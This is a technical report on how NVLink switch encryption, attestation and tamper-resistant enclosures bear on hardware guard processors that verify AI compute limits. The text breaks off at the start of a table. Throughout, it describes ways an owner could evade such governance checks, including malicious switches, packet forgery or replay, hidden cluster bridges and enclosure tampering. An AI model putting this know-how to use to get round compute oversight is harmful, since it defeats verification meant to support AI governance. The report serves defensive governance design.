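# Hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption through NVLink switches in governed AI racks

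## NVLink racks and guard processors

NVLink is NVIDIA's proprietary high-speed link between accelerators, the chips that do AI's heavy computation (here mainly NVIDIA graphics processing units, or GPUs). In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, the links run through NVLink switches, chips that forward data from one accelerator to another and can also copy it or add it up. Engineers can encrypt this traffic hop by hop or end to end. In hop-by-hop encryption, each link is encrypted separately, so every switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again. In end-to-end encryption, the sending accelerator encrypts the data, only the receiving accelerator decrypts it, and the switches forward ciphertext they cannot read.

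The difference between hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption matters to cloud customers because it determines which chips can read their data. It also matters for AI governance research that proposes adding guard processors to AI hardware. These are separate, auditable processors that monitor or limit what the accelerators do. A guard processor can learn little from encrypted traffic without the keys, but a switch that decrypts the traffic is one more chip that an inspector has to trust.

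### Why large models span many accelerators

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPUs have at most 288 GB of memory each, so the parameters alone fill about seven GPUs. Training needs several times that much additional memory for gradients (the corrections that training computes for each parameter) and other working data. Developers also spread models across more chips than they need for memory, because the work then finishes sooner.

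Large-scale AI training divides work among accelerators in several ways, usually at once. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, benchmarked five such schemes on up to 2,400 GPUs by reproducing the communication each one causes. In data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different data and then combine their gradients. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different accelerators, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so each accelerator computes a partial result, and the group must add these together before continuing. Expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, places specialised sub-networks on different accelerators. The model sends each token (a word or piece of a word)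 to a few of these sub-networks, so every accelerator may need to send data to every other.

Tensor parallelism depends especially on fast links. It does its additions with an all-reduce, which sums the data of all participants and gives each the total, and the group needs one at every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that one layer takes about 0.2 milliseconds across eight GPUs on switched NVLink. It estimates that this is 10 to 30 times slower over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a processor and its devices, and advises against splitting a layer more than two ways over PCIe.

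Raffi and colleagues list message sizes for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each copy of the model occupies 32 GPUs, arranged in eight pipeline stages of four tensor-parallel GPUs. Each GPU puts 33.6 MB into every tensor-parallel all-reduce and 4.4 GB into the exchange that combines gradients across copies. It also passes 134.2 MB to its neighbour in the pipeline for each of 16 microbatches, the slices of data that move through the pipeline in turn. The model has 80 layers, ten to a stage. If each layer needs only one all-reduce on the forward pass and one on the backward pass, which is fewer than usual, then in one training step a GPU in the middle of the pipeline puts about 10.8 GB into tensor-parallel all-reduces, 4.3 GB into pipeline hand-offs and 4.4 GB into the gradient exchange.

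A 72-GPU rack can keep the first two amounts, some 15 GB, entirely on NVLink. This figure is estimated from message sizes, not measured, and splitting the model differently would change the share of traffic on NVLink. Developers put the most frequent exchanges on NVLink or its competitors because, according to *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026), these links offer about ten times the bandwidth of the data-centre network that joins one group of GPUs to the next.

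The limit is the size of the NVLink domain, the set of GPUs that NVLink joins. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster with eight GPUs per domain, where any group of more than eight has to use the network outside the domain. An NVL72 rack can fit much larger groups in one domain. NVIDIA warns people who schedule jobs on these racks that performance drops sharply when a job extends beyond the domain.

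### Inside an NVL72 rack

The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs into one domain. Its 18 compute trays hold four GPUs and two CPUs each, and its nine switch trays hold two NVLink switch chips each, for a total of 18. Every GPU has 18 NVLink links, and according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, one is dedicated to each switch chip. Raffi and colleagues describe the same wiring in the later GB300 version. The links run through a passive copper backplane at the rear of the rack.

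Each of the 72 GPUs has 18 links, for a total of 1,296. NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists 72 ports on each switch chip, so the 18 chips have 1,296 ports, one for each link. Each switch chip has a link to every GPU in the rack, and no GPU has an NVLink cable straight to another. Data going from one GPU to another therefore crosses exactly one switch chip, and the sender has 18 parallel routes to choose from. If the GPUs spread their traffic evenly, each chip handles an eighteenth of it.

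These links mostly carry memory access. A GPU can read from or write to the memory of a GPU in another tray while a program runs. NVIDIA's *Overview* explains that the information needed to set up this sharing goes over Ethernet, while the reads and writes go over the NVLink backplane. The reads and writes don't pass through the network cards, so they would bypass a guard processor on one of those cards.

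NVLink bandwidth figures may cover one direction or both. The 1.8 TB/s per GPU that NVIDIA quotes for the GB200 NVL72 is the sum of 900 GB/s out and 900 GB/s in. The rack's figure of about 130 TB/s is 72 times that, so it includes each transfer twice, once as it leaves one GPU and once as it reaches another. The switches can therefore carry about 65 TB of distinct data per second. NVIDIA's figure for a single switch tray, 57.6 terabits per second, covers one direction (144 ports at 400 gigabits per second). Nine such trays give 64.8 TB/s each way, which matches the estimate of about 65 TB/s.

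The same bandwidth figure can also mean different things for different chips. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* gives a one-way bandwidth of 900 GB/s for a Blackwell GPU, while NVIDIA gives 900 GB/s as the total for both directions on the older Hopper generation.

The Rubin generation doubles the bandwidth and keeps the same number of GPUs. The network figures in the table are for the separate links that carry traffic out of the rack.

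| | GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Directions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | |
| NVLink links per GPU | 18 | 36 | |
| Switch chips per switch tray | 2 | 4 | |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | both |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | about 130 TB/s | about 260 TB/s | both |
| Network bandwidth per GPU | 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s) | 200 GB/s (1.6 Tb/s) | one |

In each direction, a GPU in the GB200 rack has 18 times as much bandwidth on NVLink as on the outside network, and a Rubin GPU has nine times as much. NVIDIA advertises NVLink on the GB200 as 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet, but that figure counts both directions for NVLink and only one for Ethernet. On either GPU, a guard that watched only the outside network would miss the path with by far the most bandwidth.

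### Authenticated encryption and attestation

Authenticated encryption hides data and lets the receiver detect whether someone on the line has altered it, which encryption that only hides data does not. The common algorithm for fast links is AES-GCM. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for guard processors, Petrie and Aarne (2025) choose AES-GCM for traffic between governed accelerators.

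The two ends share a secret key *K*. For each message the sender takes a nonce *N*, a number that need not be secret but must never repeat under the same key. The AES cipher turns the key, the nonce and a running counter *i* into a stream of random-looking blocks. The sender combines each of these with a block of the message, *Pᵢ*, by XOR, an addition of bits without carrying:

*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N, i)*

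The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again to recover *Pᵢ*. The sender also computes an authentication tag, a short check value that nobody can produce without the key, from the ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. The tag can also cover unencrypted data, such as an address that a switch has to read, so that the receiver can detect any change to it.

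Reusing a nonce is a serious failure. Two messages with the same key and nonce get the same stream, so an eavesdropper who combines the two ciphertexts cancels it out:

*Cᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ P′ᵢ*

That exposes how the two messages differ, and often the messages themselves. Petrie and Aarne warn that even one repeat could let an attacker infer the secret key. More exactly, a repeat leaks the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, not the AES key, but an attacker can use that value to forge messages that the receiver will accept.

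AES-GCM suits fast links because its keystream does not depend on the message. Hardware can compute the keystream in advance, so only the XOR has to happen as the data passes through, and the authentication tag can follow a moment later. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte. For all the NVLink traffic of an H100, a Hopper GPU, this would use about 3% of the chip's computing power, and less with dedicated circuits.

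Two properties of AES-GCM matter for governance. Anyone who holds the key can both read and forge messages, so a valid tag proves only that some holder of the key wrote the message. Encryption also leaves the volume and timing of traffic visible, so a guard without keys can still count bytes.

A secure channel is of little use if the wrong device is at the far end, so a verifier uses attestation to check the device before trusting it with data or keys. The device holds a private signing key in its hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with its identity and fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The verifier then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

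The same method can produce a record of a training run. In the schemes that Petrie and Aarne describe, hardware keys in the processor and the GPU sign a temporary key and a record of the initial software. The temporary key then signs any code and data the developer loads later. An auditor can check the developer's logs against the signatures.

Attestation identifies the firmware but does not show whether the firmware has flaws. Anyone who extracts the signing key can attest to anything. Attestation also does not stop a developer from running other software that produces no record. To prevent that, a governance scheme needs some control over the hardware itself.

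### What a guard processor checks

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a proposal for that kind of control. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. Nobody should be able to get around the check without destroying the chip, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. The proposal is meant to help rival states, which might accept limits on AI development if they could verify each other's compliance, but will not open their data centres to one another and have no third party they all trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an open-source processor next to the accelerator as that trusted party. It calls this a guarantee processor, another name for a guard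 processor.

It would check, among other things, the total computation behind a model. Each guard attaches a signed receipt to its accelerator's intermediate results. If three accelerators contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a result, a later receipt can certify *X + Y + Z*, and the last one can certify only that the total is below an agreed limit. The developer's methods stay private. Petrie and colleagues also use receipts to support claims that something did not happen. If the receipts account for a data centre's full capacity, no capacity remains for a secret training run.

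Attackers could also target cluster size. A small group of accelerators with little bandwidth to the outside cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that such a group could be exempt from closer checks. The exemption works only if the group is isolated, and Petrie and Aarne list a hidden bridge that merges supposedly separate clusters as a likely attack.

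Guards would also track data flows, for instance to show that a model's weights have only gone to approved devices. Data flows matter for the other checks too because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an accelerator viewed alone may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Only the traffic shows that it is part of a very large run, and inside an NVL72 rack most of that traffic is on NVLink. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss a large system built from several networks that barely communicate, because each would look like a separate model. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single model, so a lower limit could partly compensate for this gap.

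An owner could defeat all of these measures by physically tampering with the hardware, so a secure enclosure has to protect it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, that detect a breach and immediately trigger the erasure of secret keys or the destruction of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne believe that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

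An enclosure can surround a chip, a tray, a rack or something larger. Large enclosures are quicker to design, but failed parts inside them are harder to replace, and one breach exposes many GPUs. The enclosure's size also determines where encryption is necessary. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, NVLink data leaves protected space on its way to the switch, whereas an enclosure around the whole rack also contains the backplane and the switches.

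### Two different adversaries

Much of the relevant technology comes from confidential computing, a set of hardware modes that hide a customer's data and code from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA says that Blackwell's version protects the confidentiality and integrity of data on NVLink. The suspected attacker in this setting is the operator, either a cloud company or a rogue employee of one. The customer wants the protection to work, can demand attestation from the GPUs before sending any data, and would mostly harm himself by giving away a key.

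In a governed rack, the customer is also a potential adversary. It may own the building, choose the software, employ the technicians and gain from turning the protection off. Hiding the customer's data from outsiders does not stop the customer from using it to train a forbidden model. The attestation evidence has to convince an outside verifier, who may receive it only through the owner's network.

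This adversary's strength depends on the case, and Petrie and Aarne consider several. A company evading domestic rules has to keep the secret among a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, although Volkswagen involved dozens of people in cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly breaks a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped design the hardware that is supposed to constrain it. A state that breaks the treaty openly could assign thousands. Tamper evidence does not deter such a state because it no longer cares about being caught. Only an enclosure that disables the chip in time would help.

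Confidential computing and governance also differ in how many devices an attacker must compromise. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to compromise only one accelerator, while Petrie and Aarne estimate that a state evading a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions. Governance can therefore tolerate some compromised devices where confidential computing cannot, provided that compromising one device does not make it easy to compromise many others.

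The two settings differ most in physical access. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne noted that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A customer who rents from a reputable cloud company may accept that risk. For an inspector, such tampering is the central threat, including tampering with a switch that decrypts traffic. The switch chip is in the owner's building, has links to all 72 accelerators, and lies outside any enclosure that surrounds only the accelerators.

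## What happens to a packet under each kind of encryption

Suppose GPU 3 in an NVL72 rack writes 256 bytes into the memory of GPU 41. The data leaves GPU 3 on one link, crosses a single switch chip and reaches GPU 41 on another link. An attacker could tap either link or tamper with the switch. Both kinds of encryption protect the data from a tap, but only end-to-end encryption also protects it from the switch.

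NVIDIA does not publish the NVLink specification, but it has disclosed enough about early generations to trace the unencrypted write. The best guides to the encrypted versions are public standards for similar connections: PCI Express (PCIe), Ethernet, and UALink, an open rival to NVLink.

### The write in plaintext

GPU 3 first builds a packet around the data. NVIDIA's slides on the first generation of NVLink describe a packet as a header followed by up to 16 data units of 16 bytes each, with an extra unit for the upper part of the address when needed. The 256-byte write fills all 16. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of attacks through NVLink, reverse-engineered the undocumented second generation and found the same 256-byte limit.

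The header carries a checksum, which the switch recomputes when the packet arrives. If the result doesn't match, GPU 3 resends the packet. AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2018* (2018), a live blog of NVIDIA's talk on its first NVLink switch, reports that this check happens separately on each hop and that packets carry physical memory addresses. The switch looks up the destination in its routing table, picks the port for GPU 41 and sends the packet on. GPU 41 repeats the check and writes the data to memory. According to *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019), the first switches could also check the address on the final hop, and management software monitored the routing tables to prevent out-of-range access.

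Nobody holds a key in this case, and the data is readable on both links and inside the switch. The checksum catches electrical noise but not tampering, because its formula is public and involves no secret, so an attacker who changes the data can compute a new checksum. The automatic resending, which engineers call a "replay", is no defence against a replay attack, in which someone captures a valid packet and sends it again later.

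### The write encrypted hop by hop

Hop-by-hop encryption uses two keys for this write. GPU 3 and the switch share key A, and the switch and GPU 41 share key B.

1. GPU 3 encrypts the packet with key A and adds an authentication tag. Its count of packets sent on this link serves as the nonce. It can encrypt the address along with the data, because the switch will decrypt the packet before routing it.
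2. The switch recomputes the tag with key A and its own count of packets received on the link. If someone on the link has changed, removed or repeated a packet, the tags do not match.
3. The switch decrypts the packet, reads the address and picks the port for GPU 41. The whole packet is now in plaintext inside the switch chip.
4. The switch encrypts the packet with key B, using a separate count for the second link, and attaches a new tag.
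5. GPU 41 checks the new tag with key B and its own count, decrypts the packet and writes the data to memory.

The counts prevent replay attacks from a tap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains the method for traffic between a CPU and a GPU. Both ends keep a count, and the receiver uses its own count instead of a number in the packet. When an old packet arrives again, the receiver's count has increased, so the tag no longer matches.

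Each count protects only one link, which leaves a gap at the switch. A malicious switch could send GPU 41 the same write twice, each time with a fresh count and a valid tag, and GPU 41 would accept both. The switch could also change the data between steps 3 and 4. The tag lets GPU 41 verify that the packet came from the switch, but not that GPU 3 sent it.

The switch also needs a lot of extra circuitry. A switch chip in the GB200 rack can take in 3.6 TB/s across its 72 ports and send out the same amount, and it would have to decrypt all the incoming data and encrypt all the outgoing data. At the 75 operations per byte that Petrie and Aarne estimate, each chip would perform 540 trillion operations a second for encryption and decryption alone, which in practice means dedicated circuits at every port.

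### The write encrypted end to end

In the end-to-end version, GPU 3 and GPU 41 share a key that the switch does not have.

1. GPU 3 encrypts the 256 bytes but leaves the routing information readable. It computes a tag over both, with its count of packets sent to GPU 41 as the nonce.
2. The switch reads the routing information, picks the port and forwards the encrypted data and the tag unchanged. It can still check for transmission errors, since a checksum needs no key, but it cannot verify the tag.
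3. GPU 41 recomputes the tag with the shared key and its own count of packets from GPU 3. If the tags match, it decrypts the data and writes it to memory.

With end-to-end encryption, plaintext exists only inside the two GPUs, and the authentication tag protects the packet all the way from one to the other. If the switch alters the packet, repeats it or delivers it to another GPU, the receiving GPU rejects it, provided no other GPU holds the same key. The switch can still drop or delay packets. GPU 41 would detect a missing packet when the next one failed to match its count, but if no more packets arrived, it would need a timeout.

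Packets on a single link arrive in order, so hop-by-hop encryption can use a simple count. Counting is harder for end-to-end encryption because two GPUs are connected by 18 parallel routes, and packets that cross different switch chips can overtake one another. A receiver that kept a single count for the pair of GPUs would then reject legitimate data. An end-to-end design could keep a separate count for each route, or it could put a number in each packet and have the receiver track which recent numbers it has already accepted.

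### How the switch can read routing information without being able to change it

A switch with no key needs some readable bits in each packet to choose among its 72 ports. Seven bits are enough, since they can distinguish 128 destinations. The packet's length must also be readable, or at least fixed, so that the switch can find where each packet ends. Only the receiving GPU needs the exact memory address.

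The AES-GCM tag can cover these readable fields, which Intel's *Cryptographic AES* calls "additional authenticated data". The sender divides the readable header and the ciphertext into 16-byte blocks, adds a block that records their lengths, and computes the tag *T* from all these blocks, *X₁* to *Xₘ*:

*T = (X₁ · Hᵐ) ⊕ (X₂ · Hᵐ⁻¹) ⊕ … ⊕ (Xₘ · H) ⊕ S*

Here *H* is a secret value derived from the key, *S* is a block of keystream that AES-GCM reserves for the tag, and multiplication is in a finite field. If the switch changes the header block *X₁* by *Δ*, the correct tag changes by *Δ · Hᵐ*, which the switch cannot compute without *H*. The switch can read the header, but GPU 41 will detect any change to it.

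The tag can cover only fields that stay the same for the whole journey. *Stream Routing and IDE Enhancements for PCIe*, an Intel patent application (Harriman, 2021), describes how the PCIe tag covers the header and data but not the sequence number and checksum, which belong to a single link.

Leaving other fields unauthenticated can be dangerous even when the data is encrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes an example in the channel that carries commands to the GPU. The commands are encrypted, but the pointers that mark positions in the command queue are not protected. An attacker on the host machine could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands without decrypting them.

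PCIe encryption originally left the whole header readable. Version 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the address. *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (Chhabriya, 2024) lists four settings, which hide the address from bit 2 up to bit 17, 25, 33 or 41. An observer can then tell only which block of 256 KB, 64 MB, 16 GB or 4 TB the address is in. If each GPU had its own 4 TB block of addresses, far more than a Rubin GPU's memory needs, the strongest setting would reveal which GPU a write was for but not where in its memory the data went.

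Harriman proposes hiding the entire address and having the switch route on a stream ID instead. This number identifies the connection between two ports and is already in every encrypted PCIe packet. The change would also fix a mismatch in the current design, which assigns keys by stream but routes packets by address. If someone misconfigures the addresses, a packet can reach a port that lacks the right key, and the resulting error looks exactly like an attack.

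### What stays visible

How much an observer can still read depends on the design and on where the observer sits.

| Design | Readable from a tap on a link | Readable inside the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | everything | everything |
| Hop by hop, whole packet encrypted | sizes, timing and volume | everything |
| Hop by hop, header readable | addresses, packet types, sizes, timing and volume | everything |
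| End to end | destination, any other readable header fields, sizes, timing and volume | the same as from a tap |

End-to-end encryption can expose more to a tap on a link than hop-by-hop encryption does, because the packet's destination must be readable on the links as well as in the switch. In PCIe, the readable fields also include a bit that selects between two sets of keys, a bit that marks traffic from a protected environment, and the stream ID.

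In the Llama example from Raffi and colleagues, each GPU exchanges data with the same three GPUs at every layer and regularly passes results to a neighbour in the pipeline. From packet destinations and sizes alone, an observer could probably work out which GPUs form a group, the order of the pipeline stages and how long each training step takes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies a similar leak between CPU and GPU, where timing may reveal the size of a transfer or whether the GPU is active.

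Designers can hide some of this by padding packets to a fixed size and sending dummy traffic when a link is idle, but both use up bandwidth. A malicious switch could use whatever stays visible to choose which traffic to disrupt.

### PCIe and Ethernet as precedents

PCIe's encryption standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), supports hop-by-hop encryption through link streams and end-to-end encryption through selective streams. A link stream protects traffic between two directly connected devices, while a selective stream can cross a switch (Solomon, 2023, *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*). If each device has a link stream to a switch between them, the switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. With a selective stream, the switch forwards the encrypted packets unmodified and can at most copy the ciphertext. Some links carry both types of stream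 at once.

If someone secretly inserts a switch into a direct connection, a link stream breaks because the devices fail to set up a secure connection. A selective stream is designed to work across switches, as long as they can pass the encrypted packets through. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this "flow-through" support as a requirement for any PCIe switch between a CPU and a GPU that use IDE.

For both types of stream, IDE encrypts the data and authenticates the whole packet, according to the chip-design company Cadence. The authentication tag is 96 bits long, which would add about 5% to a 256-byte payload. To save bandwidth, IDE allows one tag to cover several packets, but the receiver then has to wait for the last packet before it can verify the first. Writes, requests that need a reply, and replies each have their own sub-stream with a separate count, because PCIe allows some kinds of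 traffic to overtake others.

Keeping packets in order has proved difficult even in a public standard. In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in IDE. One was a missing check that could let an attacker reorder traffic so that the receiver used outdated data. The other two could let the receiver accept old or incorrect packets after a request timed out or a stream changed keys. An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the connection, which a malicious switch has. Intel and AMD confirmed that the flaws affected them, while the notice lists NVIDIA as unaffected. The people who reported the flaws found them by examining the specification, which outsiders cannot do for NVLink.

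Ethernet's MACsec is the standard example of hop-by-hop encryption. In Extreme Networks' description of its switches, an administrator gives the ports at both ends of a link the same secret, and the ports block all traffic until they have authenticated each other. They then protect everything on the link with AES-GCM. Each switch along the path decrypts the traffic, so it can examine the contents of packets and not just their addresses, which is called deep packet inspection. A company that runs its own network may want this for security monitoring, but a cloud customer who distrusts the network's operator would consider it a leak.

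### UALink uses both designs

UALink, whose first specification appeared in April 2025, connects up to 1,024 accelerators through switches. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes its encryption as end to end and includes a diagram of two accelerators with a switch between them. The stated aim is to protect a customer's data on the network and its switches from the company that runs the infrastructure. If the switches decrypted the traffic, the customer would have to trust hardware that company controls.

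The way UALink packs its traffic also affects where encryption can go. According to *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (Onufryk, Kalyanasundharam and Petersen, 2025), one 64-byte transmission unit can hold requests for several accelerators, and the switch routes them by source and destination numbers. The switch has to separate these requests to send each to the right port, which it could not do if the whole unit were encrypted. An end-to-end design must therefore encrypt each request separately. UALink 1.0 does this for both requests and responses.

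Two articles from Synopsys, which sells UALink components, describe UALink 1.0 in different words. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) refers to security for "point-to-point accelerator links", and *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up* (Shukla, 2026) describes the encryption as "at the link level". Kalyanasundharam's account carries more weight because Kalyanasundharam co-chairs the group that wrote the specification and explicitly shows the path through the switch. "Link" in the Synopsys articles may mean the connection between two accelerators.

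The current version, UALink 2.0, came out in April 2026 and lets switches take part in computation. Shukla explains that a switch still forwards ordinary traffic untouched. To combine data from several accelerators, for example by adding up gradients, it can decrypt the data, process it and encrypt the result. The switch then becomes part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that the system's security depends on. A write from accelerator 3 to accelerator 41 would be protected end to end, but the switch would decrypt gradients from the same two accelerators to add them up. The switch could also read the ordinary traffic if both kinds of traffic used the same keys.

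UALink leaves two choices open that matter in a governed rack. The customer's own protected environment configures the encryption, which makes sense when the customer is the party to protect but not when the customer is the suspect. Protection against tampering and replay is also optional. Without it, a switch can change encrypted data in a predictable way, because flipping certain bits of an AES-GCM ciphertext flips the same bits in the decrypted data:

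*(C ⊕ Δ) ⊕ keystream = P ⊕ Δ*

An attacker who controls the switch and knows or guesses part of the original data *P* can choose *Δ* to replace that part with any other data. Authentication prevents this, and it may not have to cover all traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that hardware too slow to encrypt all its traffic could instead check authenticity pseudo-randomly, with a small fraction of the overhead. An attacker who could not predict the checks would risk detection with every change.

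### What each design gives up

The trust boundary is the set of components that may see plaintext and must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Hop-by-hop encryption puts every switch inside this boundary, which lets the switch inspect data, enforce rules about its contents and do part of the computation. End-to-end encryption puts the switches outside the boundary for secrecy and tampering, but a switch without keys cannot inspect the data or usefully add it up. A guard processor at such a switch could not read the data either unless it had the keys.

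### The phrase "every link is encrypted"

The phrase "every link is encrypted" describes both designs. In either one, someone who taps the link from GPU 3 to the switch or the link from the switch to GPU 41 finds ciphertext. The designs differ inside the switch, which the phrase doesn't cover.

Descriptions of NVIDIA's hardware are often just as ambiguous. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that on Blackwell "the NVLINK pathway is also encrypted". Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe data as encrypted "on the NVLink fabric". A fabric includes its switches, so this could mean that the data stays encrypted inside them. But Asad and Grunseid measured performance on an eight-GPU server and explicitly did not audit its security. Neither description rules out decryption in the switch.

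The same confusion occurs with PCIe, even though its specification is public. The Linux kernel patch *PCI/IDE* (Williams, 2024) introduces IDE as "link encryption", but it detects support for selective streams, which can cross a switch without being decrypted. The patch's code is more precise than its description because it has separate flags for link streams, selective streams and flow-through support.

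Comparing the traffic on the links before and after the switch would help an inspector tell the designs apart, but it would not be enough. If the encrypted data is identical on both links, the switch has not encrypted it again, but it could still hold a copy of the key and read the data as it passes. If the encrypted data differs, the switch may have decrypted it, or it may have replaced only an outer layer of link encryption around data that it cannot read. The inspector also has to find out which chips hold the key to the data itself.

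## What NVIDIA's switches do, from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA has treated NVLink traffic differently in each of its last three GPU generations. Hopper's confidential computing leaves it in plaintext, so the customer has to trust the switches. On Blackwell servers with eight GPUs, NVIDIA encrypts this traffic, and the switches probably forward ciphertext that they cannot decrypt. For the Rubin rack, NVIDIA advertises protection across all 72 GPUs but does not explain on its product page what happens to the traffic inside a switch.

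| System | Does NVIDIA encrypt NVLink? | Can the switches read the data? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight-GPU server | no | yes | NVIDIA documents and a staff reply |
| Blackwell, eight-GPU server | yes | probably not | encryption: NVIDIA documents and a staff reply; switches: an outside company's statement and inference |
| Blackwell, NVL72 rack | not documented | presumably yes | inference from NVIDIA documents |
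| Rubin, NVL72 rack | yes | unknown | NVIDIA product page and a press report |

These answers apply only while confidential computing is on. When it is off, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs exchange plaintext, so a governance scheme that relied on NVLink encryption would also have to check that confidential computing is on.

### Hopper leaves NVLink in plaintext

Confidential computing on Hopper began with one GPU per customer, so there was no NVLink traffic to protect. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. The virtual machine exchanges encrypted data with the GPU over PCIe.

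For models that need more GPUs, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four NVLink switches in a server. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not over NVLink or through the switches. It works only on air-cooled servers with exactly this set of GPUs and switches.

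Protected PCIe gives one customer the whole server, so no other customer's software shares the NVLink links, but it doesn't encrypt the traffic on them. The customer still has to trust the switches, which handle everything in plaintext. NVIDIA includes the switches in attestation alongside the GPUs.

NVIDIA left out encryption for performance reasons. Its announcement of the mode lists NVLink encryption as "removed", which suggests that an encrypted version existed at some stage. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* outlines what encryption between Hopper GPUs would involve. Each pair of GPUs would need its own key. The sending GPU could not write directly into the receiver's protected memory, so it would put ciphertext in a small unprotected buffer. The receiver would then copy the ciphertext and decrypt it into its protected memory.

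Only ciphertext would pass through the switches, so this would be end-to-end encryption. But every transfer would need extra copying, and programs could no longer directly read and write another GPU's memory, which is NVLink's main purpose.

In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply apparently from NVIDIA staff confirmed that a physical attack could expose NVLink data, but gave three reasons why it would be difficult. Equipment that decodes NVLink is probably scarce, because the technology is proprietary. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach it. Attaching it might also disturb the signal enough to slow the server or corrupt data, which the customer might notice. The reply described Protected PCIe as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

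These obstacles would deter a rogue employee of a cloud company more than the owner of a governed rack. A state could probably build its own decoder, and if the owner is the attacker, the person who notices the corrupted data is the person who caused it. The obstacles apply only to taps on the links. An attacker who controls a switch needs no decoder, because the data is already in plaintext there.

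### Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs

In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode that gives one confidential virtual machine up to eight GPUs and encrypts the NVLink traffic among them. Customers could not yet use the mode. In its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary.

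In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a reply also apparently from NVIDIA staff promised the feature for a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with NVIDIA driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists two eight-GPU Blackwell products, the HGX B200 and HGX B300, as supporting NVLink encryption.

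According to the same forum thread, Blackwell avoids a large slowdown because NVLink has its own cryptography hardware, which runs at close to the links' full speed. An outside measurement in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) fits this explanation. Data moved between two B300 GPUs in one confidential virtual machine at 510 GB/s while the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt at most about 14 GB/s, so encrypting this one transfer on a CPU would take around 37 cores.

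Yin and Wang did not repeat the 510 GB/s copy with confidential computing off, so we cannot tell how much encryption slowed it. The copy ran at 57% of the 900 GB/s that a Blackwell GPU can nominally send, but unencrypted copies also fall short of the nominal rate.

The driver's report is also the most direct evidence from outside NVIDIA that the encryption is on. Neither Yin and Wang nor the two groups that measured the overhead of encryption tapped a link to check for ciphertext.

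### What NVLink encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid compared four B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) did the same with eight B300 GPUs. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models on confidential hardware. Their results are especially useful because they also tested eight H200 GPUs from the Hopper generation, which has the same kind of confidential mode but without NVLink encryption.

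| GPUs tested | NVLink encryption | Bandwidth kept on large transfers | Delay added per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
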